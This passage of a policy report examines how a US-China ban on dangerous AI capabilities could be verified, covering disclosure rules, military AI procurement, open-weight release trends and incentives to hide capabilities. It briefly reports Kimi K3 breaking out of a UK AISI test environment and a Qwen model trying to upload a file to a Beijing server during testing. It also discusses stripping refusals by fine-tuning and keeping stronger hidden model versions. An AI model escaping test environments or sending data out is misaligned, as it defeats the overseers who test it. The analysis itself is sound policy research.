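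| Chinese draft rules on open-model release | Developers of open models, presumably | Undecided | Undecided | Nothing about any particular model yet |
| Chinese technical reports and weights | Companies that choose to | Design, training, benchmark scores and often the model itself | The public | Can read the reports and test any model whose weights are public |

For their released models, leading American companies generally disclose through public documents, while leading Chinese companies report to the government and publish the weights. Reports on American models that stay inside a company go to state officials. China also has public registration lists, but they contain little that would help to enforce a capability ban.

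American system cards cover a model's dangers in some detail but include little about how the company built it, while Chinese technical reports tend to do the reverse. When a Chinese company publishes the weights, foreign testers can make up for much of what its report omits by testing the model for dangers themselves. When the company withholds the weights, outsiders may have neither a serious account of the dangers nor a way to measure them.

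### Two analysts and a ban on autonomous cyberattack

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty banning models that can carry out cyberattacks without human direction. Each government suspects that companies in the other country already have such a model, and asks an analyst to check using public documents and downloadable files.

The analyst in Beijing starts with GPT-6 Astra, a closed American model. She can learn that:

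- OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity.
- With its safeguards off, it broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network.
- The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Without running any tests, she would probably conclude that Astra breaches the ban. She couldn't learn the model's size, what the American government found in its own tests, or what OpenAI has told California about models it uses only internally.

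Her counterpart in Washington looks at Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published. He can:

- read the model's size and design from the files, whatever Moonshot says about them.
- retrain it to stop refusing, then test how well it attacks a replica network.
- compare his results with those of UK AISI and CAISI.

Ding and Anderson add that Kimi K3 broke out of one of UK AISI's test environments but didn't try to attack other companies' websites. A reader still couldn't learn what Moonshot told the CAC, or whether the company has an unpublished model that is better at hacking.

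There is now more reason to doubt that a released model is the strongest version its developer holds. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Either company might still hold a version that is better at hacking, unless it left hacking material out of the training data from the start. The analyst probably can't tell from the released model whether the company left that material out.

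When he turns to Alibaba's closed flagship, he has much less to work with:

- The CAC's list can tell him when Alibaba registered the service, if it has done so.
- Alibaba's own announcements give him benchmark scores that he can't fully check.
- Older Qwen models with public weights give him a rough idea of what the company could do when it released them.

Ding and Anderson also report that recent Alibaba models have weaker offensive abilities and stronger defensive ones. This may well be true, but Alibaba has a commercial reason to want people to believe it, because China's draft export rules target models that are too good at hacking.

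American state law might eventually help the analyst in Washington. New York's act covers any frontier model deployed or operated even partly in the state, and doesn't exempt foreign companies. If Alibaba used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train its flagship and offered it to customers in New York, it would have to publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. New York might struggle to enforce this against a company in Hangzhou, and Alibaba could avoid the requirement by not offering the model in New York.

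### What a treaty would do to candour

The analyst in Beijing learned so much about Astra partly because no treaty punished OpenAI for telling the truth. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the company's next model can carry out attacks by itself. If OpenAI would disclose the ability 80 per cent of the time when a model had it, and would never claim it falsely, a system card that didn't mention it would lower her estimate to 17 per cent. Under a ban with heavy penalties, the company might disclose it only 30 per cent of the time. The same silence would then lower her estimate only to 41 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

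American state laws would still prohibit a large developer from lying about catastrophic risks or leaving out the required summaries. But the developer could redact test results on national security grounds, and the federal government would probably encourage it to. A ban could therefore reduce what the two governments learn from each other's companies unless the treaty gave inspectors another source of evidence.

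Moonshot can't withdraw evidence in the same way, because foreign governments already have copies of Kimi K3. But it could stop publishing new models, as Alibaba has done with its flagship, and the US government would then have little information about them beyond a registration list and Moonshot's own claims. If OpenAI stopped publishing voluntary test results, the Chinese government would still have the summaries that California requires, except for whatever OpenAI could justify redacting.

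## What outsiders can see of military and other state AI programmes

Outsiders learn very little from disclosure rules for companies about what an army does with a model after buying or downloading it. But governments release some information about their own AI work, and reporters and researchers have found out more.

### From contractors to classified networks

Governments often buy AI from companies instead of developing it themselves. In July 2025 the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it apply AI to national security work, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). In China, iFlytek Digital won 20 AI-related contracts from the military in 2023 and 2024, including one for speech translation and another for a system to help with decisions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul,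 Bresnick and Chou, 2025) classifies iFlytek Digital as private because the company reports no state ownership, but cautions that many such firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

State-funded laboratories also do AI work. The US Department of Energy owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and does AI research. In China, the Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, won five of the PLA's AI contracts. One was for algorithms that detect magnetic anomalies, which can help a navy find submarines.

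The armed forces also adapt models themselves or have companies do it for them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of leading American models tuned for military use. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, helped build a military chatbot on an American open-weight model.

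### What the United States reveals

The Pentagon publishes a budget request every year that describes most research programmes line by line, although it withholds the details of classified ones. Its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, is also public. The American military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", as The Decoder notes, and the directive explains who has to review a weapon before the military can field it, but doesn't cover how well any weapon works. The Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, publish audits of how the military manages its AI projects, but often leave out classified findings.

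Contract announcements name companies but usually give little detail about the work. In May 2026 eight companies, including Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon didn't say how much it was paying each of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* reports that officials also didn't explain in detail how they would use the tools on these networks, which handle some of the military's most sensitive information.

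Much of the rest comes from lawsuits, leaks and public quarrels. The Intercept, an American news site, sued for the Pentagon's AI contract records under freedom-of-information law. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the military's close relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on those records. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) found that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". In August the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Gemini on its internal AI portal, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) adds details from unnamed sources. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude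 during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

The request for minimal refusals is the most useful of these details for enforcing a capability ban. A tester in Beijing who sees the public ChatGPT refuse a hacking request can't assume the Pentagon's version would refuse it too. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has said guardrails are "negotiable" with each company.

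Classification hides the military version's weights, tuning data, test results and most of the tasks it performs, and can hide them even from the company's own staff. Hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. This secrecy is a problem for any treaty that relies on whistleblowers, because the engineers who trained the original model may have nothing to report about the military one.

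### What China reveals

The PLA publishes a surprising amount about what it needs because it wants bids from companies that have never worked with it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 of the PLA's unclassified requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has done the largest studies of these records.

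Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sought AI for targeting, detecting ships and submarines, making deepfakes, and defending or attacking networks. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The researchers had no information on how well any resulting system worked or whether the PLA adopted it.

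McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, looked at who won the contracts. In 2,857 award notices from the same two years, they found 1,560 winners, 338 of which had won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of those repeat winners reported no state ownership, but state-owned firms won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000 compared with $170,000 for private firms. An earlier CSET study also found that most suppliers were private. It drew on more than 66,000 procurement records from eight months of 2020, according to The Record.

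The 2,090 award notices that included a price totalled only $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Training one leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so these contracts are unlikely to include an attempt to build one from scratch. McFaul and colleagues had no classified notices, so the PLA may be doing that in secret. But McFaul and Bresnick believe, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, that China's most capable models come from its commercial laboratories. If so, the PLA has good reason to adapt those models, as it appears to be doing.

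Patents, journal papers and state media add some detail. Reuters reviewed hundreds of such documents for an article carried by the Taipei Times (2025). It reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. A dozen PLA tenders mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed, and an organisation can patent something it never builds.

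### Access to Chinese records has narrowed

The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are sensitive and no longer online, so their report doesn't cite them individually. As a result, other researchers can't easily check the report's interpretation of them.

*The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) describes rules from February 2025 that ban publishing undisclosed military information online, including details of weapons tests and units' capabilities. The PLA had already cut off access to its air force and navy newspapers, and a leading military journal also appears to have become unavailable. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* reports that the government also makes commercial data providers restrict foreign users.

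Research like CSET's may be part of the cause. *China clamps down on access to public data* (McFall, 2023) reports that work by American think tanks on links between China's army and its civilian industry helped prompt an earlier clampdown.

A great deal of material is still available. *China's Army in 2025* (Allen, 2026) assembles a very large collection of primary sources on the PLA's ground forces, and McFaul and Bresnick used procurement documents from as late as 2026.

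### How Chinese military researchers adapted Llama

The best-known example of an army building on an open model is ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot reported in late 2024. According to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024), six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They hoped it would eventually help with planning and command decisions, but didn't say whether the People's Liberation Army had put it into service. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce its licence's ban on military use. One of Meta's research leaders called the amount of data "a drop in the ocean".

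Cheung (2024) reports in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that ChatBIT beat another Llama-based model on two standard measures of translation and summarisation. Those measures compare a model's wording with that of reference answers, so a high score is no evidence that ChatBIT could plan a military operation. Accounts differ on whether ChatBIT was built on the original Llama or Llama 2, so an outsider might test the wrong one.

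Cheung also describes a method that Chinese researchers use to adapt Llama, called low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small grids of new numbers alongside them. For a grid of weights with d rows and k columns, the number of additions is

r × (d + k),

where r is a small number that the developer chooses. A typical grid in a Llama model of this size has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million weights. If r is 8, the developer adds about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3 per cent. An army could keep those additions in a small secret file beside an untouched copy of the public model. Anyone who downloaded the public model would then have more than 99 per cent of the numbers in the army's version, but none of what the army had taught it.

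Sometimes the army adds another program to a published model. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system made rapid adjustments. They reported that this raised their simulation scores by about 25 to 31 per cent. Someone testing Llama 2 alone could not have measured that improvement.

### Newer cases in both countries

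Chinese military buyers have since turned to Chinese models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for DeepSeek-based tools. McFaul and Bresnick describe one in which a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a practice network like the replica grid in the earlier example. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This is the closest public evidence to the army model imagined earlier, although a unit could also use a cyber range to train defenders.

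In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a declared facility. The request doesn't prove that the laboratory got the chips. The Wire China found that other PLA purchasing records also don't indicate whether restricted hardware reached the military.

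The American military is also adopting open models. Its deal with Nvidia covers the company's Nemotron models, which TechSpot says are useful for defence because people can inspect and modify them. A tester in Beijing can download Nemotron but not a version that the Pentagon has modified, so testing the public version would show only the minimum that the Pentagon could do with Nemotron.

### What the records can prove

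Outsiders can often learn that a programme exists, what it is for and what it has bought. A request for proposals is weak evidence of capability, partly because armies ask for things they don't yet have. In an invented example, a foreign government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Anhui unit has a model able to attack power grids. If units with such a model would publish a request like this 30 per cent of the time, and units without one 20 per cent of the time, seeing the request raises the estimate only to 60 per cent. Finding no request would be even weaker evidence, since a classified programme wouldn't publish one.

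A project may also disappear from the public record once it starts to work. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that performs well on a public contract can win follow-on contracts that the PLA doesn't advertise.

Outsiders usually can't check the performance figures that military researchers publish. A team at Xi'an Technological University claimed that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task it said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this, and the speed doesn't show whether the assessments were good. Criticism from inside the military may be more credible, because the critics have less reason to exaggerate. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese defence researchers who found that one DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable advice, including overly aggressive choices of target. But their findings apply to the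 versions they tested, which may differ from those the PLA uses.

This evidence only partly supports the claim that a ban would burden open societies more than closed ones. In the earlier example, a free press and independent courts raised an army's chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.3. A gap like that is plausible for a use ban, since the American press reported Claude's role in real operations. It is harder to defend for a capability ban, because outsiders still have no reliable measurement of what a secret military model can do in either country. American reporters and courts have exposed contracts, disputes and a request for fewer refusals, and Chinese procurement notices have exposed detailed military ambitions.

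## How open American and Chinese developers have been, 2023 to 2026

American companies led the open release of AI models in 2023. By 2026, Chinese companies published nearly all of the best downloadable models, and outsiders could use the strongest American models only through their developers' own services. A ban that inspectors could enforce only against published weights would have mainly affected American companies in 2023 and Chinese companies in 2026.

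### Who published what

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it offered the model only through its own interface. Meta published Llama the same year, which helped to popularise open-weight language models, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. More than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Google began publishing a family of smaller models called Gemma in 2024 but kept its main Gemini models closed.

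DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known model to reason at length before answering. R1 didn't fully catch up, but it was the first highly capable open model of this kind. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent released a series of open models in the following weeks. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, then launched GPT-5 two days later without releasing its weights. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the larger gpt-oss model scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150.

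In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, while DeepSeek published V4 and Moonshot published Kimi K2.6. At the end of that month Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported that the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from companies based in China. The best from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* reported that Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra became the strongest American open model in June, scoring 48 on Artificial Analysis's index against 54 for Kimi K2.6.

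American companies still publish open-weight models. Thinking Machines, a start-up, published its first model, Inkling, in July. In November, Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* ranked the company's Inkling 2 Small fourth among open-weight models, behind models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Meta published Muse Glimmer in August.

Alibaba has switched more than once between opening its top models and keeping them closed. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an interface. Graham Webster of Stanford writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Alibaba first kept its top model proprietary shortly before April 2026. Both accounts can be right, because Qwen3-Max scored no higher on Epoch's index than an open Qwen model from two months earlier. In August 2026 Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time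 it had agreed to open a Max model, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights and promised only smaller open models from the same generation.

| Company | Weights published | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama series (from 2023), Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Muse Spark (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
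| Google | Gemma series (from 2024), including Gemma 4 (April 2026) | Gemini series |
| Anthropic | None | Claude series |
| Nvidia | Nemotron series, including Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | – |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (July 2026), Inkling 2 Small (by November 2026) | – |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025), V4 (April 2026) | – |
| Alibaba | Many Qwen models, including Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025), Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
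| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026), K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | K3 and K3.1 Pro for under two weeks each |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (February 2026), GLM-5.2 (June 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GLM-5.3 for two weeks |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6 (September 2026) | – |
| Tencent | Hy4 preview (August 2026), Hy4 (November 2026) | – |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (November 2026) | – |
| ByteDance | Some smaller models | Its top models |

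Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Tencent announced Hy4 the same day and promised the weights soon. It has apparently released them, because Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (&gt;150B)* ranks Hy4 among the leading models with downloadable weights. Baidu published a version of ERNIE on 5 November. Open releases aren't limited to the United States and China. The French company Mistral also published the weights of its Large 4 model that week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

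### What came with the weights

Chinese developers generally do not release their training data and code, as ChinaTalk points out, but Moonshot shared more than most with Kimi K3. The company published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

OpenAI published its worst-case study alongside gpt-oss. Tencent described its safety work on Hy4, which included removing cyberattack material from the training data. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that Tencent's own security laboratories then found no outstanding offensive risk, and that the model scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biology experiments.

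Baidu's release was a base model, which has been trained on text but not yet trained to hold a conversation. That makes it awkward for customers to use, but easier to test because there are probably fewer refusals to train away. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max and released no technical report at launch, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

Even a published model can be hard to run. The files for Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.56 terabytes, and running the model requires a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors. A government laboratory or a well-equipped university can manage that, but most individuals can't.

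### Why companies opened and closed their models

Chinese executives have mostly cited customers and reputation as reasons for open release. Z.ai's Li Zixuan said American buyers wouldn't accept a Chinese model they could use only through the company's interface. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said Chinese open models were becoming a yardstick for developers worldwide and an important subject for foreign researchers. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (People's Daily, 2026), which quotes Yang, gives the industry ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models.

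People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, also argues that a company that publishes a model's weights can still charge for running the model, adapting it or building agents with it. Moonshot's terms for K3.1 Pro fit that argument, since they let ordinary users run the model freely but require very large operators to negotiate a separate agreement.

The Chinese government has publicly supported open release. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China. He warned in the same speech about how fast AI was advancing.

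By November, developers were talking more about safety. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become great enough to do real harm. Alibaba said it had removed data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills but kept data on finding and fixing software flaws (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). American companies have given similar reasons for caution. OpenAI relied partly on its finding of little added risk when it decided to publish gpt-oss, though that finding doesn't explain why it wanted to publish. Mark Zuckerberg launched Muse Glimmer with a call for lower barriers to open models in the United States.

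Analysts' explanations go further than the companies' own. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese firms, which were close behind the leaders, gave up revenue in exchange for trust, brand recognition and users around the world. The Financial Times columnist June Yoon emphasised chips, arguing in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* in early 2025 that open release let developers abroad improve Chinese models on hardware that Chinese companies couldn't buy. Yoon also argued that it made it harder for American companies to charge for their models. The chip shortage is real, but it doesn't show why Chinese executives chose to publish.

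Yoon also thought companies such as Alibaba might eventually restrict access to protect their technology and earn more from it. This looks like a good explanation of Alibaba's decision in the spring of 2026. Webster concluded that the decision was company strategy, since a government order would probably also have stopped DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which kept publishing. OhmyNews suggests that Alibaba offered the Qwen4-Max preview only by subscription to keep customers inside its own products.

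Safety is a weaker explanation for closing Qwen4-Max, because Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro in much the same way and still published it. The Commerce Ministry's proposed export controls may have given Alibaba another reason not to publish Qwen4-Max, but the company had kept models closed well before October.

### How far the open models trail

Outsiders who can test only open models get an out-of-date picture of what the best closed ones can do. Epoch AI's main estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models lag the best models of any kind by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They then counted the days since that date and averaged the results.

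The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so the researchers resampled their data many times. They used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the two tests differ. It scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model from November 2025. On the stricter test, it was therefore at least five months behind at release. The generous test can give a shorter lag because the uncertainty in both scores leaves some chance that Kimi was already level with Gemini.

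UK AISI got its figure of four to seven months for hacking more directly. It gave open and closed models the same tasks. For each open model, it then found an older closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI has less confidence in the network result because it used fewer networks, and because a model may stall on a long attack through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

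Newer figures mostly fall at the upper end of that range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a hacking-only version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing the group's research, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a shorter estimate, based on the first closed model to score as high as GLM-5.2 in Artificial Analysis' data.

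| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
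| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers aren't evidence that the gap is widening, because the researchers used different tests and different models, but most of them probably understate it. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would actually be nearly eight. That figure may be somewhat too high, since people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies that may not run open models at their best.

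All the estimates also leave out closed models that nobody outside the company has tested. The lag behind the best released models is probably about half a year, but the lag behind the best models companies hold is longer, and outsiders can't measure it.

### Open models from a closed society

Suppose a treaty bans models that can attack power grids unaided, and a closed American model gains that ability in January. If open Chinese models are six months behind, one of them gains it in July. Testers abroad download the Chinese model and confirm the breach within weeks, while the American company's earlier breach may still be undetected.

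A Chinese negotiator could therefore make the same complaint as American critics of bans. The American complaint was fairly accurate in 2023 and 2024, when Meta was the best-known publisher of open weights and a ban enforced by downloading and testing models would have exposed it early. In 2026 the most exposed companies are the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi.

Chinese developers already face scrutiny that closed developers can more easily avoid, because outsiders can test open models without the developer's permission. The AI company Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test, as Stan reports. The same month, Epoch AI's researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

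The earlier invented numbers help to compare this exposure with the effect of living in an open society. The chance of detection was 0.9 for an open developer, 0.3 for a secret programme in an open society and 0.1 for one in a closed society. If those figures also hold for companies and the penalty is 10, a company that overlooks a banned ability in its own model faces these expected penalties:

- 9 for a Chinese company that publishes its weights.
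- 3 for an American company that keeps its weights closed.
- 1 for a Chinese company that keeps its weights closed.

On these numbers, publishing weights matters much more than the political system. The claim that open societies carry the greater burden holds when we compare OpenAI with ByteDance, but not with Moonshot. OpenAI and ByteDance both keep their best models closed, but OpenAI also faces American reporters, courts and state disclosure laws. New York's law is unlikely to narrow that difference soon. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as of 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.

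The claim may also be true of the two countries' armies, since neither publishes the weights of its secret models. However, American leaks and lawsuits haven't yet revealed how capable those models are.

A 0.3 chance of detection may currently be an underestimate for a leading American company, because OpenAI chose to publish its "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra and to let UK AISI test the model without safeguards. A ban with penalties would give OpenAI a reason to publish less and allow less of this testing.

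Treaty drafters also couldn't count on the present pattern lasting. Meta released a closed flagship model in April 2026 and an open model in August, and Alibaba changed its approach to releasing models between August and November. Negotiations could easily take longer than that, so a rule that seemed to affect mainly Chinese companies when talks began might affect mainly American ones by the time it came into force.

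## Whether capability bans would push developers from open release to closed programmes

Meta and Alibaba each switched between open and closed release during 2026, with no international ban in place. A capability ban would give developers a new reason to stop publishing their models, because outsiders can test a closed model far less thoroughly than an open one. How many would stop depends on what else they could do with a model that exceeds the limit.

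### Three responses to a ban

Suppose a company's testers find that a model it planned to publish can shut down the replica power grid. The company could keep the model closed and hope that nobody finds out, or publish it unchanged and risk the penalty. It could also remove the ability before publishing, or publish a weaker version and quietly keep the stronger one.

The earlier model of detection and penalty helps to compare these choices. As before, the chance of detection is 0.9 for a published model and 0.1 for a closed one, and the penalty is 10. Let o be what openness is worth to the company in customers, reputation and improvements by outsiders. Let c be the full cost of removing the ability, including whatever the company loses by no longer having it. All these numbers are illustrative. Compared with keeping the model closed in a world without a ban, the company gets:

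- o − 9 if it publishes the model unchanged.
- −1 if it keeps the model closed.
- o − c if it removes the ability and publishes.

Publishing unchanged therefore beats closing only if openness is worth more than 8. Removing the ability beats closing if c is less than o + 1, where the 1 is the expected penalty that a closed developer still faces.

| Company | o | c | Publish unchanged | Keep closed | Remove and publish |
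|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that needs foreign users | 6 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| Cloud company that mainly sells online access | 1 | 3 | −8 | −1 | −2 |
| Developer whose coding model is much worse without its hacking skills | 6 | 8 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Without a ban, all three companies would publish, since openness is worth something to each of them. With a ban, the start-up removes the banned ability and still publishes, while the other two close their models. So a ban pushes only some open developers into secrecy. They close their models when openness is worth little to them or when the banned ability is hard to separate from useful ones, as hacking may be.

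Removal may also fail. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that testers will later restore the ability by fine-tuning the published model, and that the treaty punishes the company if they do. Removal then carries an expected penalty of 2, and is better than closing only if c is less than o − 1. A treaty that protected developers whose models had passed the tests available at release would avoid this extra incentive to keep models closed.

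Publishing a weaker version while keeping the stronger one is the hardest response for outsiders to spot, because testers who download the weaker version see the same files whether or not the company kept the original. Here c is the sum of r, the cost of producing the weaker version, and b, the value of the banned ability to the company. The company gets o − r − b if it gives up the ability, and o − r − 1 if it publishes the same weaker version but keeps the original. It therefore keeps the original whenever b is more than 1, as in the earlier examples, where b was 2.

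Publishing a weaker version might make the hidden original somewhat easier to detect, since testers could retrain the published model and estimate what the company could probably build. If this raised the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected penalty would rise from 1 to 3, and an ability worth 2 would no longer be worth hiding.

### The dispute over California's SB 1047

Californians argued about a similar choice in 2024 when they debated SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to assess whether such a model could cause "critical harm", which included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of that harm. SB 1047 was closer to a capability ban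 than California's later law, SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

Opponents predicted that the bill would especially damage open release. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that this would make programmers reluctant to build on open models. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

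Wiener denied that the bill would end open release. He pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. An amendment also shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and considered its duties modest. In effect, supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the cost of publishing safely would make companies close their models.

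Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so neither prediction has been tested directly. The bill's immediate effect would probably have been small, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model of that summer, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well below the limit.

Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 although SB 1047 had never become law, which shows that a company can retreat from open release without such a rule. But Meta might have closed its best models sooner if the bill had passed, so this doesn't show that the bill would have been harmless. Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Meta have all published weights since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. This is also weak evidence about the effect of a ban, because SB 53 doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model.

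### What China proposed in October 2026

The closest thing to a real test is a set of draft Chinese export controls. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence (Announcement 48, reprinted in Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six that the ministries want to prohibit and 17 that would need a licence.

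Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) traces the list's legal basis to the Foreign Trade Law and technology trade regulations. These are separate from China's controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

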